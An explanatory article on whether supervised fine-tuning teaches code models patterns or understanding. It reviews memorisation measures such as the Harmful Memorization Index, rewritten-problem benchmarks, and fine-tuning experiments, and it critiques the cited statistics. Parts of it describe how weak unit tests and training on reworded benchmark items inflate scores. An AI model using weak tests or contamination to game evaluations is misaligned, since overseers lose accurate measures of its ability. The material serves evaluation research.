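# Does supervised fine-tuning on code teach patterns or understanding, and how can one tell?

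## What does supervised fine-tuning do to a code model, and what counts as understanding?

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a language model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on example tasks with finished answers, until it tends to reproduce those answers. For a code model, the tasks are programming problems and the answers are working programs. SFT is short compared with the earlier training, and it usually raises the share of problems the model solves.

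A model that scores higher after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may have learned how programs work, or it may have learned which solutions go with which familiar-looking problems. Both can earn the same score on an ordinary test, and the difference shows only when a problem looks familiar but requires something new. Researchers disagree about which of the two SFT mostly produces. One side's slogan is "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", where RL is reinforcement learning, the stage that often follows SFT. The dispute is hard to judge without exact definitions, because "memorise" has several meanings in the literature and "understand" has even more.

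Summing the even numbers in a list of whole numbers is a small problem that illustrates the difference. A reference solution in Python takes two lines.

```python
def sum_even(nums):
    return sum(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0)
```

The expression `n % 2` gives the remainder after division by two, so the condition keeps only even numbers. For the list [5, 2, 8, 3] the function returns 10.

### Pretraining, imitation and reward

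Before fine-tuning, developers pretrain the model by splitting text into tokens (words, parts of words, symbols) and training it to predict each token from the ones before it. The resulting base model can often write code already, but most code on the internet is not an answer to a set problem.

OpenAI's early code model Codex shows what SFT adds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, first trained models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. They then collected about 10,000 problems from programming contest and interview sites and about 40,000 functions from open-source projects, and fine-tuned Codex on the reference solutions. Fine-tuning raised the share of 164 hand-written test problems that the largest model solved on the first attempt from 28.8% to 37.7%. The team had dropped every training problem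 that Codex could not solve in 100 attempts, so the fine-tuning set held only problems the model could already solve at least occasionally.

The quantity that SFT minimises is the negative log-likelihood of the reference answer. Write x for the problem, y for the reference answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and π for the probabilities that the model assigns. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey, give the standard form:

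L(SFT) = − average over training pairs (x, y) of Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term depends on the probability the model assigns to the next token of the reference, given the problem and the reference tokens before it. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

Calculating the fine-tuning loss doesn't involve running the program. A loop that keeps a running total also correctly adds up the even numbers, but its tokens differ from the reference solution's, so raising its probability at the reference's expense increases the loss. Changing `== 0` to `== 1` alters only one token but makes the program add up the odd numbers instead.

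In models that reason before answering, y also contains a reasoning trace, which is the written-out steps before the final answer. Yu and colleagues hold that training on long traces forces a model to learn the real mechanics of problem solving instead of surface correlations. Their survey also lists severe overfitting and limited generalisation among the known weaknesses of plain SFT. The formula is compatible with either outcome, so answering the question requires experiments.

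Reinforcement learning replaces the reference answer with a check. The model writes its own attempt, called a rollout, and a program scores it. The objective is the expected reward:

J(RL) = average over problems x of E[R(x, y)], with y sampled from π(· | x)

For code, R is usually 1 if y passes every unit test and 0 otherwise. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and checks whether the output is correct. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this reward when comparing the two kinds of training, along with a term that discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. R is 1 for both the loop and the one-line solution, and 0 for the version with `== 1`.

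*Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on reward design, calls such rewards reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the model. That is true only to the extent that the tests are good. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from a well-known set of real software bugs. The problems were chosen because a strong model often failed them, and 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or description. In one case, the tests imported a function by a name that did not appear in the description, so a correct repair under any other name failed.

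Current models go through longer sequences of these stages. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) describe a further stage between pretraining and SFT, which uses hundreds of billions of tokens of repositories, code changes and logs. Their SFT runs then use 33 or 100 billion tokens, compared with fewer than 10 billion for Codex. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 began with a small SFT stage called a cold start, went through RL, returned to SFT on the RL model's best outputs, and finished with more RL. A finished model's behaviour therefore rarely comes from a single stage, and only experiments that train two copies of the same model differently can separate the stages' effects.

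### Counting successes

The usual score for a code model is pass@1, the chance that one sampled program passes all tests. Its companion pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples does. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem in 5% of its samples, the chance that 64 samples all fail is 0.95 to the power of 64, or just under 4%, so pass@64 is about 96%. A model that rarely solves the problem in one try will therefore very likely produce a working program in 64 tries, but finding that program requires tests.

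The calculation applies to one problem at a time. Suppose one model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of its samples, while another always solves five of the problems and never solves the other 95. Both have an average pass@1 of 5%, but the first model's average pass@64 is about 96%, while the second's is still 5%.

In practice p is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew n = 200 samples for each problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the proportion of groups of k samples, chosen from the n, that contain at least one success. Substituting c/n for p in the simpler formula gives a biased estimate.

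*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with a pass-or-fail reward, the expected reward on a problem is the probability of passing, so standard RL maximises average pass@1. Pass@k better indicates which problems a model can solve at least occasionally. Averaged across Codex model sizes, fine-tuning on reference solutions raised pass@1 by 6.5 percentage points and pass@100 by 15.1 points, so in that case SFT did more than make frequent successes more frequent. Neither score can detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised the solution to a problem can have a perfect pass@1 on it.

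### What "memorisation" can mean

In its narrowest sense, memorisation means reproducing a stretch of training text word for word. *FictionalQA* (2025), a study of how models acquire facts, uses the common test for this, giving the model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it produces the rest. *FictionalQA* also notes that models very often learn a fact without being able to reproduce any document that contains it.

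An exact match is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because some text is easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on passages from Wikipedia. The model produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages in its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages outside it. Roughly a quarter of the apparent cases of memorisation were therefore good guesses. Short pieces of code are probably even easier to guess. Many programmers have independently written the even-numbers function in almost the same form, so a competent model could match the reference token for token without having stored it.

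A second sense is recall of a stored problem-solution pair, in which the model recognises a particular problem and retrieves its answer, perhaps only in outline. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the identification number of one bug in the web framework Django and a fragment of its description. The model named the right file and method and supplied the exact condition that the human repair had added. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for recall in the same set of bugs and graded it by depth, from the names of the affected files to the logic of the repair to its actual lines. Looking only for exact copies would miss the shallower grades. *BloomAPR* (2025) found that, even on a familiar benchmark, automatic repair systems produce a fix that passes the tests much more often than they reproduce the developer's own fix. Either partial recall or ordinary competence would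 explain that gap.

The remaining sense is reliance on a solution pattern where it no longer fits. Zhang and colleagues call this harmful memorisation. It occurs when a model solves a problem but fails a version with a changed requirement, writing code that still closely resembles the old solution. They combine the resemblance and the loss of accuracy into a score, the Harmful Memorization Index (HMI). The definition doesn't require the problem to have been in the training data, and a model can misapply a pattern to a problem it has never seen. This sense matters most for the question of what SFT teaches, because a fine-tuned model might copy nothing and still choose its programs by the surface features of the problem.

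Overfitting describes a whole training run in which the loss on the training examples keeps falling while the loss on held-out examples rises. A model can memorise a licence notice word for word long before it overfits, and it can misapply a pattern without overfitting at all. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers usually link memorisation to overfitting during fine-tuning, but they also cite work suggesting that some memorisation may be necessary for generalisation.

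Reuse is a fault only when the reused code doesn't do what the problem requires. Correct programs share library calls, templates and idioms. For example, nearly everyone tests for an even number in Python with `n % 2 == 0`. Zhang and colleagues argue that a measure that penalised similarity alone would count useful knowledge as a defect.

### Understanding as behaviour

This suggests a definition of understanding that does not require guessing what happens inside the model. A model understands a programming problem to the extent that its program changes when the required behaviour changes and stays correct when only the wording changes. Both conditions are necessary. A model that always returned the same memorised program would be unaffected by new wording, but it would also fail to adapt to new requirements. A model that wrote a different program for every phrasing would respond to changes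 without producing correct programs.

Understanding in this sense is a matter of degree, and it is relative to the changes that someone has tried. Djiré and colleagues point out that a sharp fall in performance on altered problems can come from memorisation or from the model never having learned what the altered problems need. Failure on an altered problem is evidence against understanding, but it is evidence of memorisation only if the model solved the original and its wrong answer resembles the old solution.

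The definition does not specify a mechanism, so a model that stored patterns detailed enough to cover every variation would count as understanding, which some readers will find too generous. It also does not require the model to explain its program or predict the program's output, and it does not cover speed or readability. In practice, "correct" means "passes the tests", so any weakness in the tests is also a weakness in the definition.

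Applying it to the even-numbers problem requires at least three altered versions. The memorising model in the table has stored the original program and returns it whenever a problem resembles the original one.

| Version | What changes | Right answer for [5, 2, 8, 3] | Memorising model | Understanding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 10 | Passes | Passes |
| Reworded | "Add up every number in the list that two divides exactly" | 10 | Passes if it still recognises the problem | Passes with an equivalent program |
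| Renamed | The list is called `w` instead of `nums` | 10 | Passes if it adjusts the name, crashes if it copies `nums` | Passes, using `w` |
| Changed rule | "Return the sum of the numbers at even positions, counting from 0" | 13 | Returns 10 | Writes a new condition and returns 13 |

Different kinds of memorisation fail in different rows. A model that only copies code verbatim fails on the renamed version, because the copied program refers to a variable that no longer exists. A model that recalls a stored pair may fail on the reworded version if the new phrasing hides the cue. A model that relies on a pattern can pass both, since "add up the even numbers" is still the right pattern, and fails only when the rule changes. A model that handles any amount of rewording may therefore still be choosing its solutions by resemblance.

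The changed rule may simply be harder than the original. The largest Codex model passed the tests in 90% of samples when asked to add one to every number in a list, but in only 17% when asked for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions. The tests also need inputs on which the old and new rules give different answers. For the list [2, 1, 4], the old program and the new one both return 6, so the recalled solution would pass a test that used only that list.

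## How can a rewritten problem expose a recalled solution?

Changing the rule in the even-numbers example exposed the recalled program because the old answer was no longer right. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure, last revised in October 2026, for whole benchmarks. They applied it to two sets of Python problems: MBPP+, which has 378 short exercises, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 longer tasks that mostly require calls to software libraries.

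### Building the rewritten problem

GPT-5 first changes one element of the reference solution's logic, then adapts the problem description to match, keeping as much of the original text as it can. One BigCodeBench task is to find the k largest numbers in a list, and its solution calls `heapq.nlargest`. GPT-5 changes the call to `heapq.nsmallest`, and the task becomes finding the k smallest.

Starting from the code guarantees that the new problem has a solution. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, started with the description instead. They had GPT-4 subtly change it, for example from counting all the vowels in a string to counting only the lower-case ones. GPT-4 then solved the new problem twice. If the two programs gave different outputs, the description was probably ambiguous, and GPT-4 revised it. The team checked every final problem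 by hand.

The rewritten problems also need new tests. For MBPP+, Zhang and colleagues keep the official test inputs and run the new reference solution to obtain the expected outputs. For BigCodeBench, they construct new tests. The new solution must pass its tests, but that doesn't ensure that the old solution fails them. In *DS-1000*, a benchmark of data science problems from Stack Overflow, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) also required their tests to reject programs known to be wrong, including solutions to altered versions of the same problem.

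Finally, a language model and four programmers check whether each description matches its program and whether the new problem is about as hard as the original. A pair is regenerated unless most of the programmers accept it. The programmers accepted 97.6% of the MBPP+ pairs and 94.9% of the BigCodeBench pairs at the first attempt. They judged the two problems similar in difficulty in 91% of the MBPP+ pairs and 79% of the BigCodeBench pairs, and the rest were split almost evenly between easier and harder. Automation keeps the cost low, at an estimated $450 or so for one round of rewrites and other variants of both benchmarks, according to Zhang and colleagues. Five of the DS-1000 team spent about 1,200 hours building theirs.

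Problems that are equally hard for a programmer may not be equally hard for a model. One MBPP+ exercise requires computing the nth decagonal number, 4n² − 3n, and its rewrite requires the nth dodecagonal number, 5n² − 4n. GPT-5 rated the two as equally difficult, since both formulas follow from one general rule. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open code model, solved the original but failed the rewrite. It may have reused the first formula or not known the second. Either would produce the same failing result, so measuring recall also requires examining the code.

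### From failed tests to an index

To compute the Harmful Memorization Index (HMI), write Sᵢ for the similarity between the model's answer to rewritten problem i and the reference solution of the original problem. The comparison uses syntax trees, which represent a program's structure, and gives a value between 0 and 1. For N problems:

Sim = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ

RAD = max(0, 1 − accuracy on rewritten problems / accuracy on original problems)

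HMI = Sim × RAD

On BigCodeBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a relative accuracy drop (RAD) of 0.4444, so it solves about five rewritten problems for every nine originals it solves. Its mean similarity is 0.2132, so its HMI is 0.2132 × 0.4444 = 0.0947.

For a single problem, each accuracy is either 0 or 1, so the index is Sᵢ if the model solves the original but fails the rewrite, and 0 if it solves both. If the model fails the original, the problem provides no evidence of harmful recall.

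Dividing by the original accuracy makes the RAD unstable for weak models. If a model solves 6% of the originals and 3% of the rewrites, its RAD is 0.5, but that value is based on very few problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare only models that solve at least 50 originals and have an original accuracy of at least 10%.

### The rewording control and the effect of model size

GPT-5 writes the new descriptions, so a model might do badly on them because of GPT-5's style. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 reword the original problems without changing their meaning, reference solutions or tests. The table gives the BigCodeBench results for the general-purpose Qwen-2.5 Instruct models that met the accuracy threshold, with the RAD for rewrites on MBPP+ in the last column.

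| Model size | Original accuracy | Reworded accuracy | Rewritten accuracy | RAD, reworded | RAD, rewritten | RAD, rewritten (MBPP+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 22.8% | 23.6% | 9.6% | 0.000 | 0.581 | 0.211 |
| 3 billion | 31.3% | 29.9% | 16.5% | 0.045 | 0.473 | 0.102 |
| 7 billion | 38.0% | 34.7% | 19.7% | 0.088 | 0.483 | 0.085 |
| 14 billion | 39.0% | 36.6% | 24.6% | 0.061 | 0.369 | 0.041 |
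| 32 billion | 44.0% | 40.7% | 27.0% | 0.076 | 0.387 | 0.000 |

The mean drop on BigCodeBench is 0.054 for rewording and 0.459 for semantic rewrites, so GPT-5's wording explains little of the loss. However, the reworded problems kept their old tests while the semantic rewrites received new ones, and if the new tests are stricter, they account for some of the gap. This is less of a problem on MBPP+, where the semantic rewrites reuse the official inputs. The mean drops there are 0.000 for rewording and 0.118 for semantic rewrites, so the effect remains but is much smaller.

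Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the control does not rule out other explanations, including a general failure to adapt to changed requirements. Such a failure would be evidence against understanding, but it would not show that the model had recalled a solution.

Larger models have smaller relative drops on both benchmarks. On MBPP+, the 32-billion-parameter model even solved slightly more rewrites than originals, 77.3% against 75.1%. The trend on BigCodeBench is less reassuring, since the largest model in the table lost 17 percentage points and the smallest lost 13. The relative drop still shrinks with size there because larger models solve more of the original problems. These models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. The effect had already disappeared on MBPP+ at 32 billion parameters, so that benchmark is probably not very informative about the strongest models of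 2026.

Specialising a model in code does not clearly reduce its HMI. At 14 billion parameters, the code-specialised Qwen-2.5 model has a higher HMI than the general one on both MBPP+ (0.0313 against 0.0113) and BigCodeBench (0.1237 against 0.0841). At half a billion parameters, the code model has the lower HMI on MBPP+ (0.0615 against 0.0722). The code models went through a lot of additional pretraining as well as fine-tuning, so these differences can't isolate the effect of SFT.

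### Which changes cause the most failures

Zhang and colleagues sorted the rewrites into nine types. On MBPP+, changes to a constraint, such as a threshold or the bounds of a loop, caused the largest relative drops in accuracy, at 35% to 38% for the two half-billion-parameter models and about 25% for the two 14-billion-parameter models. On BigCodeBench, changes to how the data are prepared, such as taking logarithms before the main calculation, caused some of the largest drops for every model. The 14-billion-parameter models lost 43% to 45% of their accuracy on these changes, which make up a third of the BigCodeBench rewrites. Swapping one function for another, such as a sum for a maximum, is slightly more common, but the same models lost 30% to 38% of their accuracy on those rewrites.

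Reversing a problem's logic, for example by asking for the smallest value instead of the largest, gave mixed results. This ought to be the best way to catch a model that recalls solutions, because the description barely changes but the old program gives the opposite of what is required. On MBPP+, both 14-billion-parameter models did better on the reversed problems than on the originals, with the general model rising from 72.1% to 80.9%. On BigCodeBench, reversals caused relative drops of 26% and 36%, but that category has only 50 problems, and the larger drop was from 22 solved problems to 14.

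This pattern is some evidence against the view that recall causes most of the failures. An extra step in preparing the data adds work to a problem, whereas a reversal does not. Human raters found no general shift towards harder problems, but if problems in some categories became modestly harder, that could still explain part of the losses.

### Does the index detect recall?

HMI is the product of similarity and the accuracy drop (RAD), so in principle it is high only when both are high. But similarity hardly varies between released models, so differences in their HMI come mostly from the accuracy drop. On MBPP+, the HMI of the general Qwen-2.5 models falls from 0.0722 at half a billion parameters to 0.0113 at 14 billion. Dividing each figure by the corresponding RAD gives a mean similarity of about 0.27 in both cases, so the sixfold fall comes from the smaller accuracy drop.

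A similarity between 0.2 and 0.3 is also hard to interpret without knowing how much any two programs for related problems resemble each other. The first version of the study supplied such a baseline. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Memorize or Generalize?*, compared the model's answer with the old reference solution and with the new one. They counted only the excess:

max(0, similarity to the old solution − similarity to the new solution)

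On rewritten MBPP+ problems, the excess was zero for all four released models tested. The most informative case was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 44.2% on the rewrites. Although that drop could suggest recall, the model's answers resembled the new solutions (0.230) more than the old ones (0.157). The current formula would still give it an HMI of about 0.044, which is its similarity to the old solutions (0.157) multiplied by its relative drop in accuracy (0.281).

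The second comparison matters because the old and new solutions differ in only one element, so a correct answer to the rewritten problem will usually resemble the old solution too. Without comparing the answer to the new solution, the index can't distinguish a model that keeps returning to the old program from one that writes ordinary code for the new problem. The excess did become positive when the team fine-tuned models on the original problems, so the comparison can detect a change.

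The 2025 score was also flawed, because it added the similarity excess to the average accuracy drop across rewritten, paraphrased and scrambled descriptions. The scrambled ones had shuffled letters and random capitals. A model could therefore receive a score for memorisation even if its code showed no sign of the old solution. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score of 0.100 came entirely from lost accuracy, nearly half of it on scrambled text. Multiplying instead of adding was a sensible correction, but the revised score should have kept the comparison with the new solution.

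Another problem is that the HMI averages similarity over all the rewritten problems, including those the model solves. Suppose a model solves 100 originals and 50 of their rewrites. If its correct answers have a similarity of 0.4 to the old solutions and its wrong answers have a similarity of 0, the HMI is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, although no wrong answer resembles an old solution. If the two similarities are swapped, the HMI is still 0.1, although every failure now looks like recall. The per-problem index averages 0 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so it is the better guide.

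Interpreting even the per-problem index requires reading the model's code. *Memorize or Generalize?* rewrites a rectangle-area problem so that the inputs are the perimeter and one side. For a perimeter of 16 and a side of 3, the other side is 5 and the area is 15. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's program subtracted twice the known side from the perimeter but did not halve the result, which gives an area of 30. The paper presents this as memorisation, but the program did respond to the new requirement, and its mistake was in the algebra. A program recalled from the original problem would have multiplied the two inputs to give 48, as fine-tuned copies of the model did.

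If the rewritten problem keeps the same input format, a more direct check is to run the failed program on the original problem's tests. If it passes, it solves the old problem. This check doesn't require measuring code similarity, and it would also catch a recalled method written in different code.

### Tests that change only the wording

Most robustness tests for code generation change a problem's description but keep the required program the same. This makes them easier to build, because the old solution and tests remain valid. *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 12,834 variants of HumanEval, the set of 164 hand-written problems on which OpenAI tested Codex. With ten paraphrases of each problem, the score of DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter code model fell from 68.0% to 60.1%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.6%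 to 54.1%. Typing errors in variable names slightly raised both models' scores.

The drop in score depends heavily on the benchmark. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Vaguer wording lowered scores by an average of 7.1 percentage points on HumanEval but only 0.2 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, since a contest problem also states its constraints, input format and worked examples, which remain when the description becomes vague. But HumanEval is also old and widely copied, while LiveCodeBench collects new problems to avoid contamination, so recall triggered by familiar wording would produce the same contrast.

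Names seem to matter as well as descriptions. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost 3.1 points on HumanEval when the description became vaguer and another 9.1 when the function and its inputs were renamed. Akli and colleagues read this as a sign that small models use the function's name to retrieve a stored solution. But Claude Sonnet 4 lost 7.3 points from the renaming, so the effect isn't confined to small models. It may not be due to recall either, since a name such as `intersperse` tells a programmer what the function should do, and the replacement `place_between` is less precise.

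Vaguer wording broke an average of 43 solutions per model and repaired 41 across LiveCodeBench's 1,055 problems, so the average change was near zero. Akli and colleagues argue that some repairs happen because the new wording removes a cue for the wrong stored solution. In a related test, they deleted a constraint from each description. One problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city in a road network, and the correct formula subtracts the longest path from twice the total length. One model subtracted the longest single road instead, but found the right formula after the researchers deleted the line that limited the length of a road.

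The explanation is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' reading of individual cases. They also cite 69 problems that at least two models failed in the original wording but solved in a vaguer one. That is not far above chance. If each of ten models improved on 41 of the 1,055 problems at random, about 58 problems would improve in two or more models. Any change to a prompt can make a borderline answer right or wrong, and this may explain many of the changed results.

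A model can also fail a reworded problem for reasons unrelated to memory or misunderstanding. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that performance on HumanEval collapsed almost completely when noise split words in the description. The models copied the noise into their programs, writing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, where the logic is right but the code cannot run.

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) measure how much a task description can be reworded before a model's code fails. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, they generate variants of a description, sort them by distance from the original and test them in that order until the first failure. They found that the code fails after smaller changes on complex tasks and advanced topics, so the distance at first failure partly reflects difficulty. Their models, which include Codex and Llama 2, are also old.

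Djiré and colleagues measure memorisation in a similar way. They paraphrase a description in five steps, each further from the original, and record the largest drop in performance between neighbouring steps. For tasks that take a program as input, they rename its variables instead. On this measure, StarCoder scored about 0.8 on the APPS benchmark, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most code-generation benchmarks. StarCoder's training data included APPS, which supports the measure. But it also included CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, where StarCoder's score showed no comparable peak.

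A stable score under rewording is even harder to interpret than a drop. Djiré and colleagues concede that a model that has seen an item many times may tolerate changes to it without generalising any further. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) shows how well recall can survive rewording. CodeLlama 7B rose from 32.9% to 67.7% on HumanEval, and CodeLlama 13B from 36.0% to 81.1%, after training on reworded versions of the problems but not the originals.

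Using both kinds of change on the same problems gives more information than either alone. Lai and colleagues did this with 20 problems from numpy-100, a popular set of exercises for the NumPy library. A later version of Codex solved the originals in 72.5% of its attempts, the reworded versions in 50.8% and the semantic rewrites in 23.6%. In 36% of cases, it still gave the original answer after the meaning had changed. This is direct evidence of recall, though from a small sample and an old model. On the much larger DS-1000, performance dropped by only 3.4% after rewording and 9.0% after semantic changes. Recall was probably so much stronger on numpy-100 because GitHub holds several thousand copies of its solutions.

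## What does fine-tuning on code do to performance on rewritten problems?

Tests on released models can't isolate the effect of SFT, so the HMI group also tested models before and after SFT. In 2025 it rewrote the problems it had trained the model on, to see whether SFT makes a model return stored answers. In 2026 it rewrote problems it had kept out of training, to see whether SFT changes a model's answers to those too.

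### Rewriting the training problems

For the 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the 283 MBPP+ problems whose rewritten versions still fitted the input format of the official tests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the reference solutions to 226 of these problems for up to 120 epochs (passes through the training set) and used the other 57 for validation. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase and a semantic rewrite of each training problem. For the rewritten problems, the last two columns of the table compare the model's answers with the old and new reference solutions.

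| Epoch | Training problems | Paraphrased | Rewritten | Validation problems | Similarity to old solution | Similarity to new solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5% | 62.8% | 44.2% | 56.1% | 0.157 | 0.230 |
| 10 | 65.4% | 65.0% | 36.7% | 56.1% | 0.295 | 0.217 |
| 20 | 82.3% | 81.4% | 42.9% | 47.4% | 0.499 | 0.234 |
| 60 | 94.2% | 92.5% | 42.9% | 45.6% | 0.612 | 0.279 |
| 120 | 94.7% | 95.1% | 44.7% | 52.6% | 0.620 | 0.283 |

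By epoch 60 the model solved 213 of the training problems, up from 139, but only 97 of the rewrites, down from 100. If it had learned how the 74 extra programs work, it should have solved more of their rewrites. Its score on the paraphrases rose almost as much as its score on the originals, so a test that changed only the wording would not have revealed this failure.

The averages also imply that the model's wrong answers came to resemble the old solutions. At epoch 60, the similarity scores for the 226 rewrites add up to about 138. No score can exceed 1, so the 97 correct answers contribute at most 97, and the 129 wrong answers must average at least 0.32. That is twice the average for all answers before fine-tuning. The true figure is probably much higher, because an exact copy of the old solution should fail the new tests, so correct answers should score below 1.

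Some of the increase in similarity to the old solutions could come from a general shift towards the coding style of MBPP+, which the new solutions may not share because GPT-4o wrote them. But similarity to the old solutions rose by 0.455 and to the new ones by only 0.049, and style is unlikely to explain a difference that large in such short programs.

Sixty passes over 226 problems is extreme repetition, and Chen and colleagues place the start of overfitting at epoch 20, when validation loss begins to rise sharply. Epoch 10 is therefore a better guide to ordinary SFT. By then the model solved nine more training problems but 17 fewer rewrites, its validation score was unchanged, and its answers already resembled the old solutions more than the new ones. This is the experiment's best evidence that SFT can encourage recall before it overfits. However, the rewrite score had mostly recovered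 by epoch 20 while similarity to the old solutions kept rising, so part of the early drop may have been temporary disruption or chance.

The validation scores are too noisy to show whether the model got worse at unfamiliar problems. It solved 32 of the 57 problems before fine-tuning, 26 at epoch 60 (the lowest score of the 12 checkpoints) and 30 at epoch 120.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did much worse after the same fine-tuning. By epoch 20, its rewrite score had fallen from 95 problems to 43, but its validation score had also fallen, from 20 problems to eight, and it solved three fewer of its training problems. The model had lost much of its general ability to write working code, so the drop on rewrites doesn't by itself indicate recall. The code it wrote is better evidence, because at epoch 120 its answers to the rewritten problems had a similarity of 0.683 to the old solutions and 0.266 to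 the new ones.

Two other studies found similar effects in smaller models. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately leaked between a quarter and all of a benchmark into the fine-tuning data of three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Scores on the benchmark rose with the amount leaked, and the inflation was smaller on newly generated variants of the problems. Leaking only a quarter lowered one score below that of the untouched model, which resembles Llama's early dip. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about what short programs do. Fine-tuning roughly tripled the model's score on the original test but made almost no difference under one method of altering the programs.

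Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune another copy of the model on different problems, which would have separated the effect of training on these particular solutions from the effect of SFT in general. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, made this kind of comparison for an earlier stage of training. They compared two versions of the open model Olmo-3-32B, only one of which had been trained on the target code, and found memorised program logic that a search for copied text would miss.

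### Attempts to reduce the effect

Chen and colleagues tried four remedies on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Two changed the fine-tuning data: one used only rewritten problems, and the other used an even mix of originals and rewrites.

Another remedy was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answer in a pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The preferred answer was the solution to the rewritten problem, and the rejected one was the original solution. Chen and colleagues class DPO as RL, but it learns from fixed pairs of answers rather than from the results of the model's own attempts.

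The remaining remedy, problem translation, involves no training. The model writes a program, and GPT-4o infers the problem that program would solve. The model then compares the inferred problem with the one it was given and writes a final answer.

| Method | Originals solved (of 226) | Rewrites solved (of 226) | Similarity to old solution | Similarity to new solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 139 | 100 | 0.157 | 0.230 |
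| SFT on rewrites | 155 | 99 | 0.397 | 0.301 |
| SFT on an even mix | 123 | 91 | 0.499 | 0.234 |
| DPO | 105 | 109 | 0.101 | 0.159 |
| Problem translation | 101 | 99 | 0.180 | 0.277 |

Only DPO increased the number of rewritten problems solved. It added nine, but reduced the number of original problems solved by 34. Problem translation reduced the number of originals solved by 38 and did not increase the number of rewrites solved, although both methods produced a correct program for the rewritten rectangle problem.

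The 2025 memorisation score fell from 0.100 to 0.022 with DPO and to 0.016 with problem translation. For these two methods, the score is just the gap between performance on the original problems and on their altered versions, so a model that failed everything would score zero. The score fell mainly because the model got worse at the originals, although Chen and colleagues present the fall as a reduction in memorisation that also lowered performance. DPO may have lowered performance because it trained the model to prefer wrong answers, which would have happened if the training pairs came with the original descriptions.

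The SFT results are harder to believe. Training on the rewritten problems left the score on those problems unchanged but raised the score on the originals. It also moved the model's code closer to the old solutions than to the new ones, although the training data contained only the new ones. A mistake in the data or the scoring seems at least as likely as a real effect.

For the even mix, both similarity figures match those for epoch 20 of the main experiment to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error. Chen and colleagues also write that accuracy on the original problems rose with either dataset, but with the even mix it fell from 61.5% to 54.4%. These results are too unreliable to support their conclusion that SFT on rewritten problems can't reduce memorisation.

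### Problems kept out of training

For the 2026 experiment, Zhang and colleagues held back about 228 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks for testing and used the rest to train three models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one copy of each model with SFT on the reference solutions and another with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how far each update can change the model. PPO started from the same model as SFT, not from the fine-tuned checkpoint, so the experiment can't show whether RL would repair any harm done by SFT.

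Zhang and colleagues conclude that SFT improves accuracy but increases harmful memorisation, and that PPO balances the two better. They also say that the held-out result does not come from memorising the tested problem-solution pairs, because the models did not train on them. It might instead show a broader failing, which is applying a familiar pattern where it does not fit.

Llama's scores changed by only a few tasks with training. The model solved 59 of the 228 held-out tasks (25.88%) before training, 63 (27.63%) after SFT and 61 (26.75%) after PPO. On the rewritten versions, it solved about 37, 35 and 39. After SFT, it solved four more originals and about two fewer rewrites, but the standard error of a score near 27% on 228 tasks is about seven tasks. These differences are too small to establish that SFT improved Llama on the originals or harmed it on the rewrites, or that PPO did better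 than SFT on either.

The choice of checkpoint adds to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues evaluated SFT at an early, a best and a late checkpoint, but they don't describe a separate validation set for choosing among them. If they picked the best checkpoint by its score on the test tasks, that selection alone could produce a gain of a few tasks.

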